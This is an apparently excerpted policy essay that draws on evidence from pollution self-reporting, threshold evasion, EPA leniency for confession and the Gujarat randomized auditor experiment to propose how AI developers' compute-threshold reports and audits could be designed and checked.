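A plant can also avoid reporting by splitting its use of a chemical, because the federal thresholds for manufacturing, processing and other uses are separate. It could make 20,000 pounds of a chemical, process another 20,000 and use 9,000 for cleaning without filing a report. Under a stricter law that Massachusetts passed in 1989, a plant that exceeds a federal threshold for one chemical has to report every listed chemical of which it handles more than 10,000 pounds in total. An AI law could similarly require a developer that crosses the compute limit with one model to report its other models above a lower limit.

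### Ignorance or evasion

Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, asked why some plants failed to report. Officials know only about the violators they have caught, who may not be typical. Brehm and Hamilton therefore used a statistical model of Minnesota facilities in 1991 to jointly estimate whether the law covered a facility, whether the facility broke the law, and whether officials detected the violation.

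In Brehm and Hamilton's study, traits that made a firm likely to be unaware of the rules explained violations better than traits that gave it a motive to evade them. The violators they identified also tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxic chemicals.

This evidence is indirect because it is based on the type of firm, not on what its managers knew. Managers of a small plant might know the law and assume that nobody will check. The data also come from one state, when the duty was only a few years old. But the result fits the common-sense view that small firms without environmental lawyers overlook rules more often.

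A higher fine can't influence firms that don't know they have to report. If 100 plants fail to report and 70 of them don't know about the duty, even a very large fine will get at most 30 to report until the others learn of the duty. A letter to every plant in the industry could get many of the 70 to report at little cost.

Ignorance is a less plausible excuse for a company that spends $70 million on a training run. Large corporations seem to respond to incentives when deciding what to disclose. The University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions* describes research by Romi on penalties that the EPA imposed between 1996 and 2006. Corporations had to disclose these penalties, but whether they did varied with the size of the penalty and their environmental performance, among other factors.

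Honest ignorance is more likely at a start-up crossing a compute limit for the first time, or at a firm that has modified someone else's model. It could also occur at a large developer whose lawyers don't know what a research team has trained. An AI authority should probably send explanations to the smaller firms and aim most of its audits at the larger ones.

### Plants that disappear from the data

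In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) measured how much of an apparent fall in pollution came from plants dropping below the reporting thresholds. The study used Massachusetts data because the state requires plants to report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release. The state's reporting form also has an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical.

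Bennear had presented an earlier version at EPA's 2004 workshop, under the name Lori Snyder. That version covers 1,092 plants from 1990 to 1999 and finds 3,758 cases in which a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. Plants answered the optional question in about a third of these cases. In two-thirds of the answers, they said they still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold. They said they had switched to a different chemical in only 7% of the answers, and that they had eliminated the chemical without a substitute in 5%.

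For plants that gave no answer, Bennear predicted the reason from their industry, the year, their past releases and how far their use had been above the threshold. Plants closer to the threshold were more likely to drop below it. That fits deliberate avoidance, but random changes in chemical use would have the same effect, since a plant using 10,400 pounds needs only a small drop to stop reporting.

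Nobody knows what these plants released afterwards, so Bennear calculated the trend under three assumptions.

| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 | Fall in on-site releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 71% |
| Keep falling at the average rate | 36% | 65% |
| Stay at the last reported level | 31% | 38% |

People who add up the published figures implicitly make the first assumption. Under the third, the worst case, the 54-point fall in total releases shrinks by 23 percentage points. Bennear's published conclusion that up to 40% of the decline may come from non-reporting is based on this case. Under the middle assumption, missing reports explain about a third of the fall in total releases and a tenth of the fall in on-site releases. If the calculation adds back only the plants that said they had dropped below the threshold,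 missing reports explain at most 15% of the fall in total releases and 17% of the fall in on-site releases.

The third assumption may not be as extreme as it looks. In 287 cases, a plant dropped below the threshold and later started reporting the chemical again, and its releases averaged 796 pounds more than before it stopped. But plants that resume reporting have increased their use of the chemical, so they are weak evidence about plants that stay below the threshold.

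Missing reports affect comparisons between plants even more. Bennear divided plants into four groups by their releases and found that up to 45% might be in the wrong group. The errors were most common in the group that looked cleanest, where as many as 66% of plants belonged in a worse group. In the group that looked dirtiest, at most 24% belonged in a better one. A plant can look clean because it uses several chemicals, each just below its threshold. Similarly, a developer's absence from the EU's list of systemic-risk models would be weak evidence that its models are harmless.

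None of this shows that plants broke the law, because a plant that uses 9,900 pounds does not have to report. The Massachusetts percentages may not apply nationally. Plants there released about 23,000 pounds on average, compared with 166,000 in other states, and the state had a strong programme encouraging plants to use fewer toxic chemicals.

Bennear suggested asking the same optional question on the federal form, or abolishing the thresholds. John Dombrowski, an EPA official at the workshop, said he had often wondered what plants did in the years they didn't report, but he said of both ideas, "that's not going to happen". The EPA was then considering raising the thresholds to reduce paperwork. In December 2006, according to the GAO, the congressional watchdog, the EPA let more plants file a short form certifying that they didn't need to submit the detailed one. Congress reversed that change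 in 2009.

An AI authority could easily require a developer that filed last year but has nothing to file this year to say whether it stopped training large models, trained smaller ones or changed its counting method. The withdrawn US federal rule would have required something similar.

### Checking reports against the air

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations measured by EPA pollution monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations.

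This comparison can't identify a dishonest plant. Traffic, weather and plants too small to report also affect a monitor's readings, so measured pollution near a plant could stay high even if the plant really cut its emissions. Still, a monitor gives officials a figure that doesn't come from the plant. The nearest equivalents for AI are cloud bills and electricity records.

De Marchi and Hamilton's other test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many sets of numbers. When quantities vary widely in size, the expected share that starts with the digit d is

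P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

In many sets of real-world figures, about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. A quantity growing at a steady rate, for example, has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with 1 as its first digit. Invented or carelessly rounded figures often don't follow this pattern.

De Marchi and Hamilton expected plants' reports for a chemical to follow this kind of pattern if the monitor readings did. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggested that plants weren't estimating these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately. The test doesn't show whether the figures were too low or whether anyone meant to deceive. Figures for the inventory as a whole seem to fit Benford's law, which is evidence against widespread fabrication.

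Honest corrections can also bias the data if only some firms look for them. ALL4, an environmental consultancy, advised plants close to a lead emissions threshold to review their emission factors, which are assumed amounts of pollution per unit of activity, because an updated factor might mean a plant no longer had to report lead to the inventory. That advice is legitimate if the new factor is better. But a plant just above a threshold has a reason to look for errors that make its figure too high, while a plant just below has no reason to look for errors that make its figure too low. A developer with a first estimate of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP has the same incentive as the plant just above. An authority could reduce this bias by requiring developers to choose their counting method before the run and explain any later change.

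### The 2001 cut in the lead threshold

In January 2001 EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead and lead compounds to 100 pounds after concluding that they were persistent substances, according to EPA's *Lowering of TRI Reporting Thresholds for Lead and Lead Compounds*.

The number of plants reporting lead rose from 1,997 in 2000 to 8,444 in 2001, and reported releases rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. Plants that hadn't reported lead the year before accounted for 33.5 million pounds of the 2001 total. So the old thresholds had left out about three-quarters of the plants but only about 8% of the releases.

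EPA had estimated that the first year's paperwork would cost $80 million, or roughly $12,000 for each additional plant. Whether this was worthwhile depends on where the lead went, since a few hundred pounds near a school may matter more than a much larger amount at a remote mine. A lower compute limit would similarly add many developers with little of the industry's total compute, and perhaps a few with small but dangerous models, so reports from developers below the present limits should be short.

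*Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) used Benford's law to compare lead reports from before and after the change. The reports became more accurate, even though the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. Under the economists' formula, both declines should have made false reports more attractive.

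Zahran and colleagues suggest that reporting improved because plants had made organisational changes to meet the rule's requirements, and because the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. The first explanation supports a separate duty to keep compute records, since a firm that has already built a good measuring system saves little by guessing. Some of the improvement could also come from the change in who reported, because the lower threshold brought in thousands of plants with much smaller releases, and figures spread over a wider range tend to fit Benford's law better.

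### The 25,000-tonne line for greenhouse gases

Under EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, emissions determine who must report and are also what gets reported. The program generally covers industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. This unit converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The program also covers suppliers whose fuels or industrial gases would cause emissions of that size, as J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) explains.

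A site emitting 26,000 tonnes can get below the 25,000-tonne threshold by cutting its emissions by 4%, or by calculating them with an emission factor 4% lower, which may not reflect a real improvement. Either way, sites would cluster just below the threshold, much as merging companies do below the merger threshold. Researchers would need fuel records or a similar independent measure to tell the two apart. They would also need data from sites below the threshold, which a register covering only sites above it doesn't have.

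The programme may not survive. In September 2025 EPA proposed to permanently end the reporting duties of 46 categories of emitters. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* reported that the extension affected about 8,200 emitters and that EPA said it would complete the repeal by October. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, written after the extension, described the repeal as unfinished and advised companies to stay ready to report.

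Industry's views of the programme are mixed. The National Association of Manufacturers notes in *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future* that it had asked for the delay. But *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the oil and gas industry tried to weaken the methane rules while keeping the federal reporting system, on which it relies. AI developers might likewise defend a reporting system that their customers or foreign regulators accept as proof of good conduct.

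Companies have less reason to prepare a report when the duty to file it might be repealed. If a report costs $40,000 and a company sees a 75% chance that the duty will end before the deadline, waiting saves it $30,000 on average. Developers covered by the state AI acts could reason the same way if they expect Congress to override those acts.

### Did publication reduce pollution?

Releases reported to the inventory fell by 45% from 1988 to 1995. EPA has called the programme "tremendously successful", and several scholars have treated the drop as evidence that publishing the data makes firms pollute less. Plant managers may have feared angry neighbours or bad press. In one survey, more than half of corporate leaders said that pressure from community activists had affected their companies.

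Bennear's study gives reason to doubt how much pollution fell, but probably not that it fell. Even if the Massachusetts plants that dropped below the threshold made no further cuts, the state's on-site releases still fell by 38% from 1991 to 1999.

The cause is harder to establish. Covered plants all began reporting at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar plants whose releases weren't published. Other environmental laws were also changing during this period. When researchers asked plants in the early 1990s why they had reduced their releases, the two most common answers were complying with regulations and protecting employees' health. Total production waste, including waste that plants recycled or treated, was increasing while releases fell.

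In a paper for the same EPA workshop, Kraft, Abel and Stephan examined 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997. States with more members of conservation groups had a higher ratio of plants that reduced releases to plants that increased them. Public pressure could explain this, but residents of those states might also have elected officials who enforced other pollution laws more strictly.

Drinking water provides better evidence. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) cite an earlier study which found that a 1996 requirement for water suppliers to mail information about violations to the households they served cut total violations in Massachusetts by 30% to 44%. Their own study, which covered more than one state, found that the basic disclosure requirement had the most reliable effects. The additional effects of mailing the reports directly or posting them online were less certain.

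Publication therefore probably reduced some toxic releases, but the inventory's totals aren't enough to tell by how much. The effect may be weaker for AI. A household that reads about contaminated water knows who supplies it and what to complain about, but few people would know how to interpret a report that a model was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A published threshold report would put more pressure on a developer if it also described the risks the developer had found.

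### From thousands of plants to a few developers

The findings that depend on large numbers of reports don't apply well to frontier AI. Benford's law can't be tested on five compute totals, and if all five lie between 1 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, their first digits will be low whether or not the figures are true. Minnesota's small violators are also a poor model for companies with large legal departments. But an AI authority, unlike EPA, can examine every report individually and ask any developer that stops filing why it did. Bennear's findings about thresholds apply more directly, because a regulator loses the same kind of information when a firm makes a small change and stops reporting, however many firms there are. The loss could be worse in AI. In 1999 the 50 largest polluters accounted for 31% of all reported releases, so EPA could miss thousands of small plants and still see much of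 the pollution, whereas one missing frontier developer could be a fifth of the field.

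## Leniency for confession and independent auditors: evidence from pollution control

A developer missing from the authority's records may still come forward if the law gives it a reason to. Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced penalties for polluters that find, report and correct their own breaches. Independent audits, which Illinois will use from 2028, are another way to uncover missing or false reports. Pollution control provides evidence on both approaches, including a randomised experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

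### What the Audit Policy forgives

A civil penalty under US environmental law generally has two parts. One reflects the seriousness, or "gravity", of the breach. The other takes back what the firm gained from it, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter. The EPA waives the whole gravity part for a firm that meets nine conditions, but it can still collect the gain. The conditions are:

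- The firm found the breach through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
- It did not find the breach through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the breach anyway.
- It corrects the breach, in most cases within 60 days.
- It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
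- It has not committed a closely related breach at the same site within three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites within five.
- The breach caused no serious harm or imminent danger and did not violate a specific order or settlement.
- The firm cooperates.

A firm that meets every condition except the first, perhaps because it found the problem by chance, still gets 75% off the gravity part. Suppose a plant saved $150,000 by skipping tests and the gravity penalty is $400,000. The plant pays $150,000 if it found the breach through its own audit, $250,000 if it found it by chance, and up to $550,000 if an inspector found it first.

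The EPA also promises not to routinely request firms' audit reports. This addresses Arlen and Kraakman's worry that a firm will avoid monitoring itself if the results can become evidence against it.

The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a breach has occurred or may have. Managers therefore can't delay the deadline by keeping bad news from decision-makers. In the earlier biology test example, outside biologists hired by the developer reported on 18 May that its model was dangerous. If the biologists counted as the developer's agents, a similar rule would have required disclosure by 8 June, two months before the risk committee met.

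The EPA's Audit Policy is still in force, largely as the agency revised it in 2000, and an online portal now processes routine disclosures automatically. But the agency's approach to enforcement has changed. In December 2025 its acting enforcement chief issued a "Compliance First" memo, which made compliance the main goal in place of long negotiation or aggressive enforcement, according to *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026). *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, an article on JD Supra, notes that the new approach stresses the Audit Policy's continued importance. *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (K&L Gates, 2026) reads the memo as a move away from enforcement. By September, *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) was describing a retreat from the agency's role in guarding clean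 air and water.

### Inspections and the decision to confess

That retreat matters because firms seem to confess when they expect someone to check. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, analyzed disclosures under the Audit Policy and found that facilities were more likely to confess if they had recently been inspected or faced another enforcement measure. Immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed also made confession more likely. Both results fit the economists' formula.

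*Corporate self policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led companies to confess. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that hadn't used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law. The choice of comparison group may explain the result. Officials often catch companies by inspecting them, so the caught companies had probably received plenty of attention too, and comparing them with the confessors reveals little about companies that nobody visits. *Coerced Confessions* is probably the better guide, though neither study is an experiment.

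Confession has always supplemented inspection. In 2005 about 1,500 facilities disclosed a breach, while the EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000. If facilities confess because they fear inspection, the agency's present approach should produce fewer serious confessions, even though the penalty discount is as generous as before.

An AI authority that has never investigated anyone should therefore expect little from an offer of leniency, and would do better to make the offer alongside its first round of questions. When the European Commission wrote to developers in August 2026, for example, it could have asked about training compute and promised lower fines to any firm that admitted and corrected a breach before the deadline for answering. The Audit Policy's terms might rule that out, because a firm that confesses after receiving such a letter has arguably waited until the regulator would have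 found the breach anyway. Relaxing that condition for a short final period seems justified when the authority has no other way of learning about a model.

### What confessing plants did next

Toffel and Short also followed plants after they confessed. Their 2008 working paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, covers 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had disclosed a breach. They matched each confessor with facilities in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years, then compared how the two groups changed over the next five years.

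After confessing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental and other one-off releases of toxic chemicals, such as a spill from a ruptured tank, than the comparison group's experience would predict. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, from an average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%. But the results differed greatly between facilities with clean records and the rest.

| Record in the year of disclosure and the two years before | Change in one-off releases | Change in inspections |
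|---|---|---|
| No violations or enforcement actions | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one | 7% fewer, which could easily be chance | No detectable change |

The matching rules out some explanations, but the facilities chose whether to confess. A new plant manager might both confess an old breach and repair the tanks, in which case the confession would be a sign of better management and not its cause. If confession is a reliable sign, regulators can use it to decide where to send inspectors, but that isn't enough to show that leniency makes firms safer.

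The data on releases also come from the Toxics Release Inventory, which relies on the plants' own reports. A plant that has improved its monitoring will probably notice more spills, which would hide some of any real drop in releases. But a plant that inspectors visit less often runs less risk if it leaves a spill out of its report.

In the final version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that regulators had moved their attention away from firms that confessed, and that those firms improved their compliance and environmental performance. The evidence from hazardous waste is less encouraging. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous waste producers in Michigan. Other research on hazardous waste found that facilities that confessed faced fewer inspections afterwards, but that those with poor records benefited most, the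 reverse of the pattern for air pollution. If a poor record makes the reward larger, a firm could confess a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a serious one.

Some EPA staff have the same suspicion. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others, while another said a confession would make her less suspicious. KKR reported itself for two missed merger filings and was accused of many other breaches, which supports the first inspector's view. Short's later research, described in *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that firms kept their promises to police themselves more reliably when regulators watched them than when regulators warned them.

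An AI authority should not relax its checks on a developer because of one confession. No developer yet has the long clean record that made confession a useful sign in the air pollution study.

### Do firms confess only trifles?

Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the breaches that firms disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the disclosed ones were typically minor. They therefore doubted the agency's claim that the policy's record proved its success. The study of 551 confessing companies is consistent with their finding, since companies used the policy more often for violations of reporting rules than for breaches of emission limits or permits.

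The policy's terms help explain this. Suppose the gravity penalty is $200,000 and the chance of detection is 20%. A firm that saved $2,000 by not filing a form pays $2,000 if it confesses and about $40,000 on average if it stays silent, so it confesses. A firm that saved $1 million by not installing a filter pays $1 million if it confesses and $240,000 on average if it stays silent. A discount that still makes firms repay their gains will mostly attract confessions to breaches that gained them little.

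Toffel and Short mention some confessions that were not trivial, including illegal shipments of hazardous waste and failures to install required air pollution equipment. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference, because inspectors look for serious breaches and have less reason to pursue a missing form.

The criticism weakens the case for leniency less in AI. A missing threshold report is itself a reporting violation, so a policy that brings in overdue forms would do much of what a threshold law needs. But a developer's gain can be closer to what a polluter saves by not installing a filter than to what a company gains by filing a form late. If the developer has skipped a year of evaluations and security work, it may have saved millions.

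### Terms for a late threshold report

Separating gravity from gain could induce the late filer described earlier to report. After 300 days, that firm owed $30 million in daily fines but would come forward only if it had to pay $20 million or less. If each day of delay was worth $40,000 to the firm, its gain was $12 million. An authority that waived the fines and collected only the gain would get the report, and the firm would have earned nothing by waiting. If each day was worth $80,000, the gain would be $24 million and the firm would not report unless the authority raised the extra penalty for concealment from $200 million to at least $216 million.

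Guerrero and Innes's *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* examines state laws from 1989 to 2003 that protected firms which audited themselves. Limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity tended to increase it. States that granted sweeping immunity may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with Arlen and Kraakman's advice against complete immunity.

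The Audit Policy denies leniency for breaches that a firm finds through legally required monitoring, a condition that would work badly for AI. If the law made developers keep a running total of compute, as the economics of self-reporting suggests it should, a developer that learned from those records that it had missed a threshold crossing would get no leniency. An AI law should allow leniency in that case, but refuse it once the authority has asked about the model.

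### Auditors whom the plants chose

Leniency relies on the firm to look for its own breach, whereas Gujarat relied on auditors. Under a scheme that began with a court order in 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. An auditor who reported a breach could expect the plant to hire someone else next time.

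Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a reform of this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the board, they randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The experiment assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
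- Independent engineers returned to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, were above the legal limit. Independent measurements showed that the true share was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as deal values do below the merger threshold, but in this case repeat measurements showed that many of those readings were false.

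Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if pollution followed a bell curve. The reductions came mainly from the plants that had polluted most.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully under the new rules but continued to understate pollution for plants that had hired them. Since the same people behaved differently under different incentives, this is strong evidence that letting plants hire their own auditors corrupted the reports.

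### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the changes, because the first three began together and no group of plants got only one of them. Random assignment removed the auditor's hope of being rehired, the central pool removed the plant's control over payment, and the repeat measurements made a false reading riskier. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, but any further improvement that year may not be due to the bonus, because by then auditors had also learned that the repeat measurements were real. A legislature that copied random assignment but left out the repeat measurements would be relying on a reform that the experiment did not test.

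Gujarat adopted random assignment in its own scheme in 2015. Evidence from elsewhere is weaker but consistent. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined thousands of audits of factory working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit, and when they had visited the factory before.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment by the Gujarat researchers, in which the board roughly doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The researchers estimated that inspections the board targeted itself cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials had a good idea which plants were the worst polluters. Random selection is therefore much more useful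 for choosing who audits a firm than for choosing which firms to inspect.

### Audits that the developer pays for

Illinois will let each large developer choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. Even under the act's independence rules, an auditor can hope for next year's contract. If an audit earns the auditor $500,000 in profit a year, and the developer would otherwise keep the same firm for four more years, losing the contract over an unwelcome finding would cost the auditor $2 million. If being caught approving a false compute total would cost it $5 million, the auditor expects to gain by approving it as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. If the authority assigned auditors, the $2 million would no longer depend on pleasing the developer.

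Central payment would be easy to arrange, because New York and Illinois already charge large developers for running their schemes and could collect audit fees the same way. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms can audit a frontier developer and some of them will have sold it other services. Developers will also object to giving an auditor they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets. An authority could let each developer veto one candidate for a stated conflict of interest, then draw at random from the rest.

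The repeat measurements used in pollution control have no good equivalent for AI training runs. An engineer can return to a chimney the following week and take another reading, but repeating a $70 million training run would be far too expensive. A second auditor could go through the same logs, but if the developer had altered them, both auditors would arrive at the same false total.

As a partial substitute, an auditor could pick a short stretch of the run at random, repeat it from the saved copy of the model and check that it leads to the next saved copy. Repeating a thousandth of the run would cost about $70,000. The results won't match exactly because of small differences between chips, and the check can't reveal a stretch that the developer left out of the logs. Another partial substitute is for auditors to visit unannounced during training and measure the chips' rate of use directly,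 much as an engineer measures emissions at a chimney. The authority would have to know about the run while it is happening, which is another reason to make the notice due at the start.

Capability tests fit the Gujarat method better. The developer still has the model after the first evaluator leaves, so a second evaluator can cheaply repeat an automated test. A large gap between the scores would be a reason to question the first score. Trials with human novices cost far more to repeat.

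Paying auditors for accuracy would also be difficult with so few developers. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single gap between an audit and a repeat reading is weak evidence that the auditor was inaccurate, and the Gujarat researchers could judge auditors fairly only because they had many readings. An auditor that examines two developers a year would give the authority almost no basis for a score. The authority could instead pay a fixed fee that covers careful work, have a second firm re-examine a few audits in depth, and bar any auditor that ignored evidence it had.
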